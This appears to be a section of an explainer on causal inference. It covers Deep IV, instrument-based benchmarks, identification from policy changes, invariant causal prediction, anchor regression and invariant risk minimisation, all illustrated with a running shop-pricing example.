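### Deep IV

The standard method for instruments, *two-stage least squares*, predicts the input from the instrument and then regresses the outcome on that prediction. It assumes straight-line relationships. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) introduced Deep IV, which replaces both stages with neural networks.

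The first network estimates the whole distribution of prices for each value of the instrument z and the other recorded variables v. The second network, h, predicts sales from price and v. Training adjusts h so that its average over the first network's distribution matches recorded sales:

E[Y | z, v] = ∫ h(p, v) dF(p | z, v)

A single predicted price would not be enough, because if demand is curved, the average of sales at $10 and $20 differs from sales at $15.

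The usual test is a simulation of airline tickets. As *Learning Decision Policies with Instrumental Variables through Double Machine Learning* (2024) describes it, sales depend on the price p, the customer type s (from 1 to 7) and a seasonal function ψ of the time of year t:

sales = 100 + (10 + p)·s·ψ(t) − 2p + noise

The effect of an extra dollar is therefore s·ψ(t) − 2, which varies with the customer and the season. A hidden shock affects both price and sales, and the price of fuel is the instrument.

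The 2016 paper used a similar simulation, in which a seller changes prices during the day as customers' price sensitivity changes. Deep IV did better than two-stage least squares and an ordinary neural network. Stronger confounding made little difference to the two methods that used the instrument.

Later work found Deep IV less dependable. The second network relies on the first, so errors in the estimated price distribution carry over into the demand estimate. In 2019, Andrew Bennett, Nathan Kallus and Tobias Schnabel reported lower errors with other neural methods, as did Liyuan Xu and co-authors in 2021. The 2024 paper uses double machine learning to reduce the effect of first-stage errors. Its method beat the other instrument-based methods in the paper's tests at every sample size.

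*BGM-IV* (2026) reports that its method had the lowest average error in all 15 versions of the airline test. With 1,000 records, the method's error was 58% to 63% below that of the strongest competitor.

Researchers obtained these results by testing their own methods in simulations where the instrument is valid by construction. The results show which estimator makes the best use of the fuel price, but not whether a real fuel price meets the conditions for a valid instrument. It might not, since expensive fuel also makes driving more expensive and could lead some people to fly instead. *Auto IV* (2021) proposes an algorithm that constructs instruments from recorded variables. This could help an analyst with many candidates, but the analyst cannot confirm from the records that a constructed instrument is unrelated to an unrecorded confounder.

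### Learning from several policies

A change of policy can also provide the missing variation. In the weekly example, one manager set X = 0.2Y, and 50% of any deviation in sales carried over to the next week. Suppose a second manager sets X = 0.3Y, and 30% carries over. Raising the response by 0.1 lowered the carry-over by 0.2, so the effect of price is −0.2/0.1 = −2. This effect can't be calculated from either manager's records alone. *A least-square method for non-asymptotic identification in linear switching control* (2024) develops this idea into a strategy for switching between controllers so that the system can be identified from the data.

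If the new manager instead charges a dollar more on average, the change of manager can serve as an instrument. Average sales fall by 200, provided average demand stays the same and customers do not care who runs the shop. The first condition would fail if the owner had replaced the manager because demand was falling.

Other methods look for relationships that stay the same across several policies or *environments*. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed *invariant causal prediction* in 2016. It assumes that policies may change how the inputs arise but not how the outcome responds to its direct causes, and that no hidden confounder affects the outcome. For each set of recorded variables, the method tests whether the outcome depends on them in the same way in every environment. It then keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes. With 95% confidence,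 these are all direct causes. If the environments are too similar, many sets pass and the method may return no variables.

Suppose one manager adds a dollar to the price for each unit of demand and another adds 50 cents. The slope of sales on price is +2.8 under the first and +4 under the second, so price alone fails the test. If the shop recorded demand, the set containing price and demand would pass, and the method would correctly identify both as causes. Without a record of demand, every set would fail, and the analyst would learn that something is missing but not what effect price has.

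*Anchor regression*, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and co-authors published in 2021, is a compromise between forecasting and estimating an effect. It uses an *anchor*, a recorded outside variable such as r or a label for the environment. The method splits the prediction error into a part related to the anchor and a part unrelated to it, then minimises

(average squared unrelated part) + γ · (average squared related part)

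With r as the anchor, the price coefficient in the shop is +2.4 when γ is 1, +0.7 when γ is 10 and −1.5 when γ is 100. It approaches the true −2 as γ grows. Setting γ to 10 gives the best worst-case forecasts if the variance of the random additions might rise to as much as ten times its old value. The method assumes that relationships are linear and that future changes will be in the same directions as past ones. Unlike an instrument, the anchor may affect the outcome directly. If it does, the worst-case guarantee still holds, but even a very large γ may not give the causal effect.

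*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), proposed by Martin Arjovsky and co-authors in 2019, applies a similar idea to neural networks. The network learns a summary Φ of its inputs for which a single final predictor w is the best possible in every environment:

minimise Σ_e Risk_e(w∘Φ), where w minimises Risk_e(·∘Φ) in every environment e

This is hard to solve, so in practice developers add a penalty when a small change to w would improve the predictions in any one environment. In the best-known test, a network classifies images of coloured digits. The colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in another and 10% in the final test. With ordinary training, the network relied on colour and scored about 17%. With IRM, it scored about 67%, while the best possible rule based on shape would score 75%.

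That success has not generalised well. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved in 2021 that IRM can fail even in a linear model if there are no more environments than misleading features. With nonlinear models, it can fail badly on data that differ enough from the training environments. Pritish Kamath and co-authors found simple problems, closely related to the coloured digits, in which the practical version of IRM misses the invariant solution. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets, and none beat careful ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. These results make IRM a poor basis for estimating the effect of a controlled input.

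An invariant relationship can still be wrong, as in the shop example. If one manager raises the price by a dollar per unit of demand and another raises it by 25 cents, the fitted slope is +2.8 under both. The weaker reaction reduces confounding but also reduces the variation in price, and the two changes cancel. Given only price and sales, IRM would accept +2.8 as invariant. Invariant causal prediction would reject it because the variance around the line differs (8.2 under the first manager and 29.8 under the second).
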